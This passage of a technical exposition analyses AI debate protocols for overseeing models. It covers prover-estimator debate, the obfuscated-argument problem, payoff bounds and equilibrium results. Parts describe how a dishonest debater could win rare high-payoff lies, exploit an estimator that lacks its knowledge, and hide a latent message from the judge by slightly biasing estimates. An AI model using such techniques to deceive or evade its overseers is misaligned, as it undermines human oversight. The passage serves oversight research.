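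Irving agreed with her assessment. He added that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, so researchers had done too little empirical work on the details.

Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, asked her to explain. She may have already known that obfuscation should only be a problem for completeness, in which case the result would surprise her less than most people who knew about the problem. Or she may have thought that Bob's answer to a dishonest argument would take too much computation in practice.

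Barnes replied that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The challenge in the original post was to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from similar-looking dishonest ones. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples given there.

The earlier argument that a number x is prime illustrates her point. The argument is obfuscated when x is actually the product of two large primes. When x is prime, every statement in it is true, and Alice knows this from a fast primality test. But if she splits the range into ten intervals each time, her argument is a chain with ρ = 10. For a 300-digit number, it needs about 300 splits before the judge can check a single candidate, so her guaranteed payoff is about 1/10^301. The theorem covers this honest argument, but the guaranteed reward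 is too small for any trainer to detect.

Barnes saw two broad reasons for hope. First, obfuscation may rarely matter in practice, because obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most claims. She thought her own 2020 recipe for constructing them might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. Second, an honest debater may usually be able to find an argument that is both compact and stable. She conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

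She also thought exceptions were easy to find and cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without seeing matched texts in both languages. Such a model could identify a correct translation without having a short argument for it that a person could check.

She also hopes for a protocol that takes account of what the debaters would notice. In some long and fragile arguments, they understand the subject well enough to go straight to any faulty branch, while in others they would have no idea where to look. A protocol that could distinguish these cases could accept honest arguments of the first kind, even long chains. The value of ρ doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on how the subclaims combine. The theorem separately requires an honest Alice to know all the answers, but even then her guaranteed payoff on a long chain is tiny.

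When asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes said that stability has to be weighed against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly the debate produces evidence about who is dishonest. The payoff formula includes both stability and compactness, since a larger ρ reduces the guarantee at every level and a longer argument adds levels. Irving named a third requirement, that Alice can answer the subclaims.

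Nobody in the exchange had data on how often honest arguments meet all of these conditions. Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

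## How the dishonest prover's payoff is capped

An honest Alice with a stable argument can count on a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). This helps training only if she can't get as high a payoff with a wrong answer. Her best chance of doing so is an obfuscated argument, because Bob can't find the flaw in it. The soundness theorem of prover-estimator debate limits the payoff she can get this way.

### The theorem

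Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator, not much larger, who keeps her average payoff below

P(Alice is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- The average covers all the questions in some fixed distribution, such as the training questions, as well as the protocol's random draws.
- P(Alice is right) is the share of those questions to which her opening answer is correct.
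- 1/ρ^(d+1) is the initial reward, with ρ and d as before.
- η is a margin of error. It can be as small as the designer likes, but a smaller η calls for a larger Bob.

"Not much larger" means that Bob is a circuit whose number of gates grows in proportion to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per split and n is the length of the question in bits. Each gate may either do a simple calculation or call on Alice's strategy.

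With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the initial reward is 1/64, or about 0.0156. If η is 5% of that, or about 0.0008, Bob can cap Alice's average payoff at about 0.0164 if she is always right, 0.0086 if she is right half the time, and 0.0008 if she is always wrong.

The theorem doesn't require Alice to make stable arguments or to know the answers to her own subclaims. Those conditions protect the honest prover. The cap holds even if a dishonest prover chooses the most fragile split she can think of and fills it with questions nobody can answer.

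She can't choose irrelevant subclaims, though, because the correct answers to the subclaims must still lead to the correct answer to the claim. Li and colleagues enforce this in their own protocol by letting the rule that combines the answers reject any split whose relevance is hard to verify. A debater who proposes such a split loses at once.

### One flaw among 144 results

To respond to an obfuscated argument, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't improve on, but he doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that splits into q subclaims, exactly one of which is false, where neither debater can do better than guess which. Bob gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate for it is off by only 1/q. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error is at most 1/q².

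The following is an original calculation of the payments. Alice claims that each of the twelve studies was positive at all twelve of its hospitals. Both debaters know that one of the 144 results was negative, but neither knows which one.

Alice answers "true". Bob gives the claim a probability of 0, so she loses the draw and gets no initial reward. In round 2 he says that exactly one study is negative and that each study is equally likely to be the negative one. Under this distribution the claim is always false, which matches the probability of 0 he gave it, so the payment is zero whatever she calls.

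Alice picks a study, for which Bob's estimate is 11/12. He says that all of its hospital results are positive with probability 11/12, and that otherwise one of them, chosen at random, is negative. This agrees with his estimate, so the expected payment in round 1 is zero too. His estimate for each hospital result is therefore 143/144.

In round 0 the judge checks the result Alice has chosen. If she calls Bob's estimate too low, she gains 1/144 when the result is positive and loses 143/144 when it is negative. Over many such questions, she lands on the negative result once in 144 times, so her expected payment is

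(143/144) × (1/144) − (1/144) × (143/144) = 0.

Calling the estimate too high reverses the signs, and the average is again zero. Under win-or-lose rewards with random checking, the same lie would earn her about +0.986.

On most questions, a dishonest prover who calls "too low" gets a positive payoff of 1/144. Occasional large losses cancel these gains, which is why the theorem has to average over questions.

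### What Alice cannot tell from the truth

The formal version of "probabilities that Alice can't improve on" is indistinguishability. Let g give the correct answers to the subclaims, and let h be Bob's distribution over the possible combinations of answers. A test f looks at the question x, one combination of answers z, and Bob's distribution h(x), and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's distribution is indistinguishable from the truth to within δ if, for every test in a given collection,

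|E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z from g − E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z from h| < δ,

where E stands for the average over questions and draws. In other words, no test in the collection returns noticeably different averages for the correct answers and for answers drawn from Bob's distribution.

The collection consists of small circuits that may query Alice's strategy. It includes every calculation she uses in the debate to pick a subclaim and to call an estimate too low or too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt the idea from outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021 for judging predictions by whether a limited observer can tell them apart from real outcomes.

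As an original example, suppose every subclaim is that some function in a pull request works, and 70% of the functions do. If Bob gives every function a 50% chance of working, a test that returns 1 for "works" and 0 for "fails" exposes him, because it averages 0.7 on the correct answers and 0.5 on his. If he says 70% every time, he passes this test.

Now suppose Alice has noticed that functions handling dates, a fifth of the total, work only 40% of the time. A test that counts only working date functions averages 0.08 on the correct answers and 0.14 on Bob's, a difference of 0.06. If δ is 0.01, Bob fails this test. To pass, he must move his estimate for date functions to within five percentage points of 40%.

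Bob still doesn't know which date functions are broken. If Alice doesn't know either, his ignorance doesn't lower his payoff on average, because he only has to match the patterns that she could exploit.

### Building the estimator

The proof builds Bob's probabilities by repeated correction, after Alice's strategy has been fixed:

1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability, 1/2^q.
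2. Look for a test that separates Bob's distribution from the correct answers by at least δ. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, shift probability towards the combinations that the test found more often among the correct answers, and away from the others.
4. Adjust the results so that they are valid probabilities again, and return to step 2.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a method that improves a guess step by step while an adversary may change how error is measured at each step. Here the adversary is whichever test currently exposes Bob. Because the tests are built from Alice's strategy, Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the process as playing Alice against herself.

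The process has to stop because a standard result limits how badly online gradient descent can do on average. After T corrections, the average difference that the tests found can be at most

3 × √(2^q) / √T.

Every correction required a difference of at least δ, so T can't exceed 9 × 2^q / δ².

A short original derivation shows where such a limit comes from. Bob's error is the sum of the squared differences between his probabilities and the correct answers, averaged over questions. This error starts below 1 and can't fall below zero. With a suitable fixed step size, each correction reduces it by at least δ²/2^q, so Bob needs at most 2^q/δ² corrections.

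The finished Bob is a circuit that repeats all these corrections for whatever question he receives. Each correction runs a test on all 2^q combinations of answers, for a total of about 2^(2q)/δ² test evaluations. The debate construction allows another factor of 2^q for writing out the whole distribution, and a factor of n × q for the size of the tests.

Dwork and colleagues published an earlier method in 2022. The computation it needs grows more slowly with the number of combinations, but it also grows with the size of the debaters, which for a neural network means the number of weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to avoid the dependence on debater size and assume that q stays small.

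### From indistinguishable probabilities to the cap

Once Bob's probabilities pass all the tests, we get the cap by replacing his answers with the correct ones and checking how much each payment can change.

At the start, Alice receives r^(d+1) if a draw from Bob's estimate matches her answer. If the draw came from the truth instead, it would match exactly when she was right. Since "does the draw match her answer?" is one of the tests, the replacement changes her average by less than δ. Her average initial reward is therefore less than

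r^(d+1) × P(Alice is right) + δ.

In each round k from d down to 1, she receives r^k × call × (outcome − p), where p is Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim and the outcome comes from his new distribution. Replacing that distribution with the correct answers changes the average payment by less than δ, because a test can calculate the payment.

After this replacement, the outcome is the correct answer to the current claim. Alice can profit only if she picked a subclaim for which Bob's earlier estimate was wrong and also called the direction of the error. But a test can run her choice of subclaim and her next call, and Bob's earlier distribution passed all the tests too. So this part of the payment also averages less than δ, and the payment for the whole round averages less than 2δ.

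In round 0, the judge replaces Bob's new distribution, so only the second comparison remains and the limit is δ. This step relies on the rule that a fresh copy of Alice supplies the evidence.

Adding everything up gives

r^(d+1) × P(Alice is right) + δ + 2dδ + δ.

The terms with δ add up to (2d + 2)δ. The paper gives (2d + 1)δ, which omits the allowance for round 0. Setting δ = η/(2d + 2) corrects the error without changing how Bob's size grows. With r = 1/ρ, the total is the bound in the theorem.

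The argument does not use ρ-stability. A fragile split can turn small errors in the subclaims into a large error in the claim, but a test can take both the claim and the subclaims as input, so if such an error helped Alice on average, the process would have corrected it.

### An estimator that exists but nobody can build

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run the procedure that constructs Bob. Step 2 compares his distribution with the correct answers, which could take exponentially long to find, and a trainer who already had them would not need a debate.

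The theorem therefore shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but it gives no practical way to find him. In real training, Bob would have to learn his probabilities from the payments, and the judge's rulings in round 0 are the only ones that bring in information from outside the debate. Pfau asked Barnes whether the existence of small circuits for Bob was too weak a result to matter in practice, and her reply left the question open.

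The size limit is also very large. This report's own calculation uses the twelve-study argument with ρ = 4 and d = 2, and again sets η to 5% of 1/64. If η were 1/64, the cap would allow a dishonest prover to earn as much as an honest prover is guaranteed.

| Factor in Bob's size | Value |
|---|---|
| 1/η² | about 1.6 million |
| 2^(3q) with q = 12 | about 69 billion |
| q × d² | 48 |
| Product | about 5 × 10^18 |

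That is the number of gates per bit of the question, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. The argument rests on only 144 hospital results, so a judge could check them all. Splitting each claim into two subclaims instead of twelve would reduce the product to about 800 million, but an argument of the same size would then need more splits.

A deeper argument doesn't necessarily make the comparison more favourable. Each additional split divides the honest payoff by ρ, so η must shrink by the same factor and 1/η² grows by a factor of ρ². With ρ = 4, each split therefore multiplies Bob's size limit by at least 16, but the number of hospital results by only 12. The limit can fall below the size of the full argument only if ρ² is smaller than q, and even then only if the argument is enormous.

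These figures are upper bounds on the size Bob needs under this construction. A much smaller trained model might do as well by recognising the patterns in Alice's subclaims directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small Bob could be for a fixed ρ.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by giving Bob explicit instructions. He assigns each subclaim a weight, keeping the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The total weight of all the subclaims then equals the fractional block sensitivity of her argument. If it exceeds ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random with probability proportional to its weight.

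If Alice says that eight of the twelve studies were positive, each of the eight gets a weight of 1/2, for a sum of 4. Bob then picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/4 if the claim is false, as in the list-of-papers example. After two splits, his chance of exposing the lie is at least 1/16 per debate, so 47 debates are enough for a 95% chance of exposing it. He doesn't need to know whether any of the studies was positive.

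Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only from individual rulings. A checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d rulings to reach the right verdict 95% of the time on an argument where every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two final questions are the same. For ρ = 4 and d = 2, that means at least 15 rulings. This result concerns the number of human rulings, so it doesn't settle how large the estimator in prover-estimator debate has to be.

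### Close to zero, but not below it

The soundness theorem caps the payoff of an Alice who is always wrong at η, a small positive number, so it doesn't guarantee that lying has a negative payoff. This matters to anyone who tests the theory by training models, as Guan and Hou did with language models in *When Debate Fails*.

Under these rules, the cap on a dishonest Alice's payoff cannot be below zero, because she can guarantee herself at least zero whatever Bob does. Even if she gives a wrong answer to every question, she can call every estimate "about right", which makes all the later payments zero. The only other payment is the initial reward, which is never negative.

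A dishonest prover can still lose if she is careless. Suppose the designer sets ρ = 4 and d = 2, and Alice defends a false claim by calling every estimate too low. If Bob expects this, he can start by giving the claim a probability of 1, and he loses 1/64 to Alice. In round 2 he tells the truth about the subclaims, so the outcome is 0 and Alice loses 1/16. If his later estimates are all correct and the judge agrees with them, neither player gains or loses anything more, and Alice's total is −3/64.

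If Alice learns from such losses, she will start calling the estimates "about right". Training can therefore push her towards a lie with zero payoff, and only the higher payoff for a correct answer gives her a reason to be honest instead.

### When Alice knows where the flaw is

The examples so far assume that neither debater can find the flaw. Gurkenglas, a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't.

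Irving answered that the two debaters are supposed to have the same heuristics. In the formal model, they share a set of callable functions. In practice, they would be the same language model or two similar ones. Gurkenglas replied that this assumption wasn't in the text. Irving conceded that he and his co-authors might have failed to state it because they had worked for years in a setting where Alice and Bob have similar abilities.

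The theorem uses the assumption in Bob's gates, which can call Alice's strategy. If her strategy can locate the flaw, a test can use this ability to expose errors in Bob's estimates, and the construction adds that test to his circuit. Bob couldn't correct the errors without access to her strategy.

An original calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose again that one of 144 hospital results is negative, which makes the main claim false, and that only Alice knows this. The designer has set ρ = 4. Bob sees no problem and assigns a probability of 1 to the claim, every study and every hospital result.

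| Alice's opening answer | Initial reward | Rounds 2 and 1 | Round 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" (wrong) | 1/64 | 0 | +1 | 1 + 1/64 |
| "False" (correct) | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

Whichever answer Alice gives, she leads the debate to the negative result, says Bob's estimate is too high, and collects a full point when the judge confirms it. If she is lying, her best strategy is to expose the flaw in her own argument. Her payoff is then far above the cap, and she earns slightly more than she would by telling the truth, because the initial reward depends on agreeing with Bob, who is wrong.

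If Bob can learn what Alice knows, losing a full point will teach him to lower his estimates. Otherwise he will keep losing. Irving wrote that Alice should be unable to hide things from Bob if he can see her thoughts or her context and the two models are similar. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, Irving expected her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. He concluded that any protocol of this kind needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows".

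Using two copies of one model may not give Bob the knowledge of Alice that the theorem assumes. In the formal debate, Alice's moves are fixed functions of the question and the messages so far, so Bob can query those functions with the same inputs and get the same answers. A real coding model could choose an input at random, write a program that fails only on that input, and keep the choice in its private reasoning. A second copy of the model would have the same skills but wouldn't know the input, so the trainer would have to show Bob the first copy's reasoning too.

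## How the two guarantees differ, and what they give together

The two theorems about prover-estimator debate hold under quite different conditions. One theorem shows that an honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and the other shows that an Alice who is always wrong earns at most η. The last column of the table gives the guarantees of doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol in which Alice writes out her whole argument.

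| | Completeness, prover-estimator | Soundness, prover-estimator | Both guarantees, doubly-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commits first | One honest Alice does well against every Bob | Alice commits, and Bob may depend on her | The designer fixes an honest Alice and an honest Bob in advance |
| Strength of the opponent | Unlimited | Any strength, because Bob can call on Alice's strategy | Unlimited |
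| Questions covered | Each question on which the conditions hold | Only the average over a fixed distribution | Every question |
| Is stability needed? | Yes | No | Not if the judge's answers never vary; otherwise small errors must not swing the result |
| Cost of failure | A true claim goes unrewarded | A false claim earns a reward | Either of these |

The order of commitment matters because having a good reply to every strategy is weaker than having one strategy that works against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, every move has a reply that beats it, but no move beats all the others. The completeness theorem guarantees that there is a single Alice who earns her reward against any Bob. The soundness theorem guarantees only that for each Alice, some Bob can hold her payoff down. If Alice changes her strategy, she may be able to exploit errors in that Bob's estimates, and the theorem then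 guarantees only that some other Bob would do better.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem because the 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues fixes honest Alice and honest Bob in advance, as two programs that must work against any opponent. The two are nearly symmetric, except that Alice writes the argument and Bob only looks for a step to dispute. Both can follow the full argument, so neither needs to know anything about the opponent. Prover-estimator debate gives up this near-symmetry so that Alice doesn't have to write out the full argument.

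A cap on the average payoff also allows rare lies with high payoffs. Suppose ρ = 4, d = 2 and the margin η is 1/1,280, which is 5% of the honest reward. If Alice tells a lie that earns a full point on one question in 1,280 and answers all the others correctly for the usual 1/64, her average payoff is still within the cap. Her lies might fall on the few pull requests where a hidden flaw does real damage, though they would hardly matter on ordinary questions.

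Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that they require stability "only for usefulness, not safety". If Alice has both a fragile and a stable argument for a true claim, training should teach her to use the stable one. If she has only a fragile one, the protocol may reject it, and people don't get the correct answer. Training may also no longer favor that answer over a false one, so a failure of completeness can lead to wrong answers too, although soundness still keeps their average payoff low if Bob plays well enough.

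### Alice leads and Bob follows

Predicting where training ends up requires combining the two theorems, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues do using a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and plays its best reply. The leader chooses the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given how the follower will reply.

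Training never finds the exact optimum, so the definition allows each player to fall short by up to α. Write V(A, B) for Alice's average payoff when she plays A and Bob plays B, and B*(A) for Bob's reply to A. An α-approximate equilibrium with Alice as leader has two properties:

- For every strategy A, Bob's reply is nearly the best he has: V(A, B*(A)) ≤ V(A, B) + α for every B.
- Alice's chosen strategy A* is nearly the best she has, given those replies: V(A*, B*(A*)) ≥ V(A, B*(A)) − α for every A.

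Alice has to be the leader because the soundness proof constructs Bob only after fixing her strategy. The same paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that each change to Alice comes from debates with a Bob who has nearly finished adapting to her current strategy. Otherwise, she could earn a full point from a lie that Bob hasn't yet learned to doubt, and training would reinforce the lie.

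### The combined theorem

The theorem says that in every such equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Here ε is a small number that sets how strict the assumptions are. Write R for the honest reward, 1/ρ^(d+1). The theorem assumes that

- η, the margin in the soundness theorem, equals εR;
- α is less than εR;
- Alice's knowledge of the subclaims and the stability of her argument each fail on at most a fraction εR of the questions.

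Let w be the share of questions that the equilibrium Alice answers wrongly. By soundness, some Bob could hold her average payoff to (1 − w)R + η. The Bob she actually faces does at most α worse than that, so she earns at most

(1 − w)R + η + α.

She could also have played the honest strategy from the completeness theorem. That would have earned her R on every question where the conditions hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues subtract 2εR for the questions where one of them fails, leaving an average of at least R − 2εR. Since her actual strategy is within α of the best available, she earns at least

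R − 2εR − α.

The lower limit can't exceed the upper one, so wR ≤ 2εR + η + 2α. Dividing by R gives

w ≤ 2ε + ηρ^(d+1) + 2αρ^(d+1),

which is below 5ε. With ε = 0.01, Alice is right on more than 95% of the questions.

| Source of wrong answers | Term | Largest share if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the conditions fail | 2ε | 2% |
| Bob's estimates are not perfect | ηρ^(d+1) | 1% |
| Training stops short of the best strategies | 2αρ^(d+1) | just under 2% |

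The assumptions are much stricter than the conclusion. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, each condition may fail on at most one question in 6,400. Some available model must therefore be able to answer all its subclaims correctly on more than 99.98% of the questions, while the theorem guarantees only that the trained Alice is right on 95%. The conclusion still adds something to the assumptions, because a model that could answer correctly might earn more by answering wrongly. The theorem rules this out for all but a few questions.

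The theorem also requires very precise training. In the same example, α must be below 1/6,400 of a point. If both debaters could be as much as 1/128 of a point short of their best, the last term alone would reach 100% and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Each additional split makes the requirement four times stricter.

The constant 5 is slightly too small for the rules as written. The proof assumes that an honest Alice can forfeit at most one point on a question where the conditions fail. But with ρ = 4 and d = 2, she could lose up to 1/16 + 1/4 + 1 over the three rounds and also miss the 1/64 she would otherwise have earned. The first term then grows from 2ε to about 2.7ε, and the total from 5ε to about 5.7ε, so the guarantee drops from 95% to about 94.3%. Requiring the conditions to fail a little less often restores the 95% guarantee.

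### Can a trainer read success from the payoff?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that a trainer can tell whether training has succeeded by looking at Alice's expected payoff. The claim follows from the upper limit in the proof. If Alice's average payoff is v and Bob is within α of his best reply, then

w ≤ 1 − (v − η − α)ρ^(d+1).

Suppose ρ = 4, d = 2, η = 1/6,400 and α is at most η. If Alice averages 0.015 points per debate, at most 6% of her answers are wrong. The trainer doesn't need to know the correct answers or check that the arguments were stable.

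But the trainer does need to know that Bob is playing well, and Alice's payoff can't show this. Consider an Alice who answers every question wrongly. On one question in 65, Bob trusts her completely, and she earns 1 + 1/64 by exposing the flaw in her own argument, as in the earlier example where only she knew about the faulty hospital result. On the rest, Bob gives her answer no credence, she calls all his estimates "about right", and she earns nothing. Her average is

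(1/65) × (65/64) = 1/64,

exactly what an honest Alice can count on.

A trainer could test for this by freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If her payoff falls, some of it came from Bob's mistakes. If it doesn't, Bob may be close to his best reply, or his training may be stuck, as it would be if Alice knew something he had no way of learning.

A low payoff is also hard to interpret, because even an honest Alice can lose points. The Alice who defended a fragile chain of twelve studies lost about 0.19 points per debate, although everything she said was true. A high payoff does not prove that the arguments were stable, because the soundness theorem allows an Alice who is always right to earn R + η whatever arguments she uses. Against a strong Bob, the payoff therefore gives some evidence about whether her answers are right, but not about whether her arguments are stable.

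The trainer also needs many debates to measure such a small number. In one of the earlier examples, Alice's total was +1/8 in three quarters of the debates and −1/8 in the rest. With results that variable, the trainer would need about 480,000 debates, each with a ruling from the judge, to estimate her share of correct answers with a standard error of one percentage point.

### Honest strategies that ignore the opponent

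Li, Xun and Chen, who helped correct the prover-estimator theorem, also worked on *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The guarantees of that paper's win-or-lose protocol hold on each question separately.

At every split, Alice states an answer to each subclaim, and these answers must together imply the answer she is defending. Bob then uses the weighting rule described earlier to either reject the split as too fragile or pick a subclaim at random. After the last split, the judge rules on one question, and Alice wins if the ruling matches her answer.

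An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, so with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, her payoff is +1. If her opening answer is wrong, Bob's weights give him at least a 1/ρ chance of following the error at each split. Li and colleagues conclude that she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which puts her expected payoff at no more than

1 − 2/ρ^d.

The reward gap is therefore at least 2/ρ^d, or 0.125 for ρ = 4 and d = 2. In prover-estimator debate, the guaranteed gap for the same argument is slightly less than 1/64, or about 0.016.

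An honest Bob should still expect to lose a single debate. Even if Alice is lying, he may catch her only once in 16 debates, which gives him an expected payoff of −0.875. His expected payoff becomes positive only if the debate runs several times and Alice must get through every run without being caught. With 11 runs, her chance of doing so drops to 49%, and Bob's expected payoff rises just above zero. If Alice is honest, Bob loses whatever he does.

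Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. In game theory, this usually means a strategy that is at least as good as any other against every opponent. Bob's procedure doesn't quite meet that definition. If Alice always hid her false answer in the first subclaim, a Bob who noticed would do better by always picking that one. The theorem proves that the prescribed procedure catches lies often enough even if Bob knows nothing about Alice's habits. That is still a great advantage over prover-estimator debate, where nobody knows how to build the right Bob. Here Bob only has to do a short calculation, so he doesn't need training.

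The theorem assumes a judge who never errs, and the protocol tolerates the judge's mistakes less well than a single debate does. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a correct final answer 2% of the time. An honest Alice then wins a single debate 98% of the time. But if she has to win all 47 runs, the number needed to catch a liar with 95% probability, she succeeds only 39% of the time, and her expected payoff is about −0.23. Counting her losses would work better than requiring her to win every run. If the judge also wrongly accepts 2% of false answers, then over 200 runs an honest Alice would lose about 4 and a liar about 16 or more.

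Bob's procedure also doesn't use his knowledge of the subject. He has to pick at random even if he sees at once which study is flawed. Like prover-estimator debate, the protocol rejects fragile arguments, including true ones.

### Why about ρ^d rulings are necessary

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for rulings. The twelve-study debate illustrates the proof. Eight of the studies are positive, each at eight hospitals, so the claim that most studies were positive rests on 64 supporting results. A checker that asks for rulings on m of these results should accept the claim.

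Now suppose we randomly choose two of the eight positive studies, and two of the eight supporting results in each, and turn those results negative. Both studies become negative and the claim becomes false, so the checker should reject it. But each supporting result had only a 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 chance of changing, so a checker that asks m questions has at most an m/16 chance of asking about one that changed. If it misses them all and Alice says the same things as before, it has exactly the same information as when the claim was true.

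The checker can therefore reject the false version at most m/16 more often than the true one. To be right 95% of the time on each, it must reject the false version at least 95% of the time and the true one at most 5%. The difference is 0.9, so m must be at least 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, which rounds up to the 15 rulings mentioned earlier. For other arguments, the weights that define fractional block sensitivity show which answers to change. These effects multiply from one split to the next, which gives the general limit.

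Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this, even though its judge asks a human at most one question when answers don't vary. The checker in the theorem is Bob and the judge combined, so every prediction Bob makes about human judgement counts as a question. The judge can ask so little only because Bob has already worked through the entire argument himself, which takes on the order of q^d steps for a full tree.

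The result also assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn how a person would answer a question is to ask them that question. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could beat the limit without this assumption, or by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### A correct verdict with a hidden message

All these guarantees concern the verdict. An Alice who wins with a true claim may still have a choice of winning arguments, and she can use that choice for purposes of her own. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what happens if she does. In their model, a debater has a task objective, which is to win, and a latent objective, which can be any other effect of the debate. It maximises

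task payoff + λ × latent payoff,

where λ is how much it cares about the second objective. Their example of a latent objective is to reveal information that the judge didn't ask for. The debate may be about whether a bridge is unsafe, for instance, while Alice wants to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame.

They apply the model to doubly-efficient debate with a judge whose answers vary. The protocol draws the outcome of each step from Alice's estimate of how human raters would answer, and the judge tolerates small errors in these estimates. Alice can use that tolerance to raise every estimate slightly if the hidden fact is true and lower them slightly if it is false.

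Suppose, as in the earlier example, that shifting every human answer by one percentage point moves the final result by at most one point. Holland and colleagues prove that a bias of less than 1/2,400 then barely affects who wins. A biased Alice could say 75.04% or 74.96% where an honest one would say 75%. If the full argument would succeed two thirds of the time, Alice wins between about 65.4% and 68% of her debates against an honest Bob, with or without the bias. So even a slight interest in the hidden message could outweigh the difference in reward.

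The information adds up over the debate. With a bias of Δ and T steps, the outcomes reveal at least some constant times

min(1, Δ²T)

of the judge's initial uncertainty about the hidden fact, provided that none of the true probabilities is close to 0 or 1. This is slow. At a bias of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. A dispute can reveal the fact much faster, because the judge then sees one of Alice's estimates directly. An honest estimate from R samples is a multiple of 1/R, and the bias can shift it to a value that shows which way she leaned.

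This result qualifies the completeness theorem, which guarantees that an honest Alice with a true claim wins often enough, but not that she wins more often than an Alice who misreports slightly. Soundness is unaffected. If the claim is false, so that the full argument would succeed less than a third of the time, a small bias still leaves Alice with less than a 35% chance of winning.

The biased Alice isn't strictly honest, since she knows her estimates are a little off. But an example in the paper's appendix involves no false statements. A program searches a list for any marked entry and reports the first one it finds. Several entries are marked, and any of them would be a correct answer. If the program looks more often in one half of the list when a hidden fact is true and in the other half when it is false, its answer gives a clue to the fact.

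As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps as well as single estimates. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time with a true claim, while an Alice whose estimates have a constant bias above a certain size wins less than 1% of the time. That size shrinks as the square root of W grows. The window must be longer than 256 steps to catch any of the biases that the original protocol is proven to tolerate. In the example above, checking a window of that length would take about 11 billion human ratings if every step needed human judgement. Alice could also keep her average error near zero by alternately raising and lowering her estimates in a prearranged pattern.

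Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that debaters in prover-estimator debate might hide information in their subclaims, and they list this among the problems they would like future protocols to address.

### Proofs without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to debate's assumptions that the two models have the same abilities and the right incentives, and that at least one of them tells the truth. They remove Bob and ask whether the judge can check Alice without him.

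The definitions are simpler without an opponent. Completeness requires that an honest prover with a true claim always convinces the verifier. Soundness requires that no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim with probability greater than δ. If the prover's payoff is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, an honest prover with a true claim gets +1, while a prover with a false claim has an expected payoff of at most 2δ − 1. These guarantees don't depend on training an honest opponent or on Bob knowing what Alice knows. But with no opponent searching for Alice's mistakes, the verifier has to rely on its own checks.

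Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that single-prover methods cannot efficiently check all computations that rely on a black box such as human judgement. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore limit their protocols to two special cases.

In one case, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if up to a certain fraction of the human answers are wrong. Alice first commits to a complete list of questions and answers using a cryptographic hash, a short code that would reveal any later change to the list. She then proves cryptographically that the listed answers lead to her conclusion. The verifier picks a few entries at random and asks a human about them. If the conclusion is false, more than the tolerated fraction of the answers must be wrong, so a modest number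 of checks is likely to find an error.

Suppose Alice commits to all 144 hospital results in the twelve-study example, and her list shows eight positive studies with eight positive hospitals each. If the claim that most of the studies were positive is false, at least four of her entries must be wrong. A random check finds a wrong entry with probability at least 1/36, so 107 independent checks give at least a 95% chance of catching her. The protocol from Li and colleagues needs only 47, because Bob concentrates on the results that support the claim. They point out that robustness in this sense is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which every answer gets the same weight.

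This version has computational soundness, which protects the verifier only against provers with limited computing power, because a prover with unlimited power could break the hash. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give protocols with statistical soundness, which are secure against any prover but require more rounds and more work from the verifier.

Completeness is demanding for the honest prover, who has to carry out the whole computation and answer every question in it. Everyone also has to agree on the structure of the computation beforehand. In prover-estimator debate, Alice can choose her subclaims as she goes and expand only one branch.

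In the other case, the source of the answers is a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so comparing Alice's version with the real one at a single random point is enough. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can.

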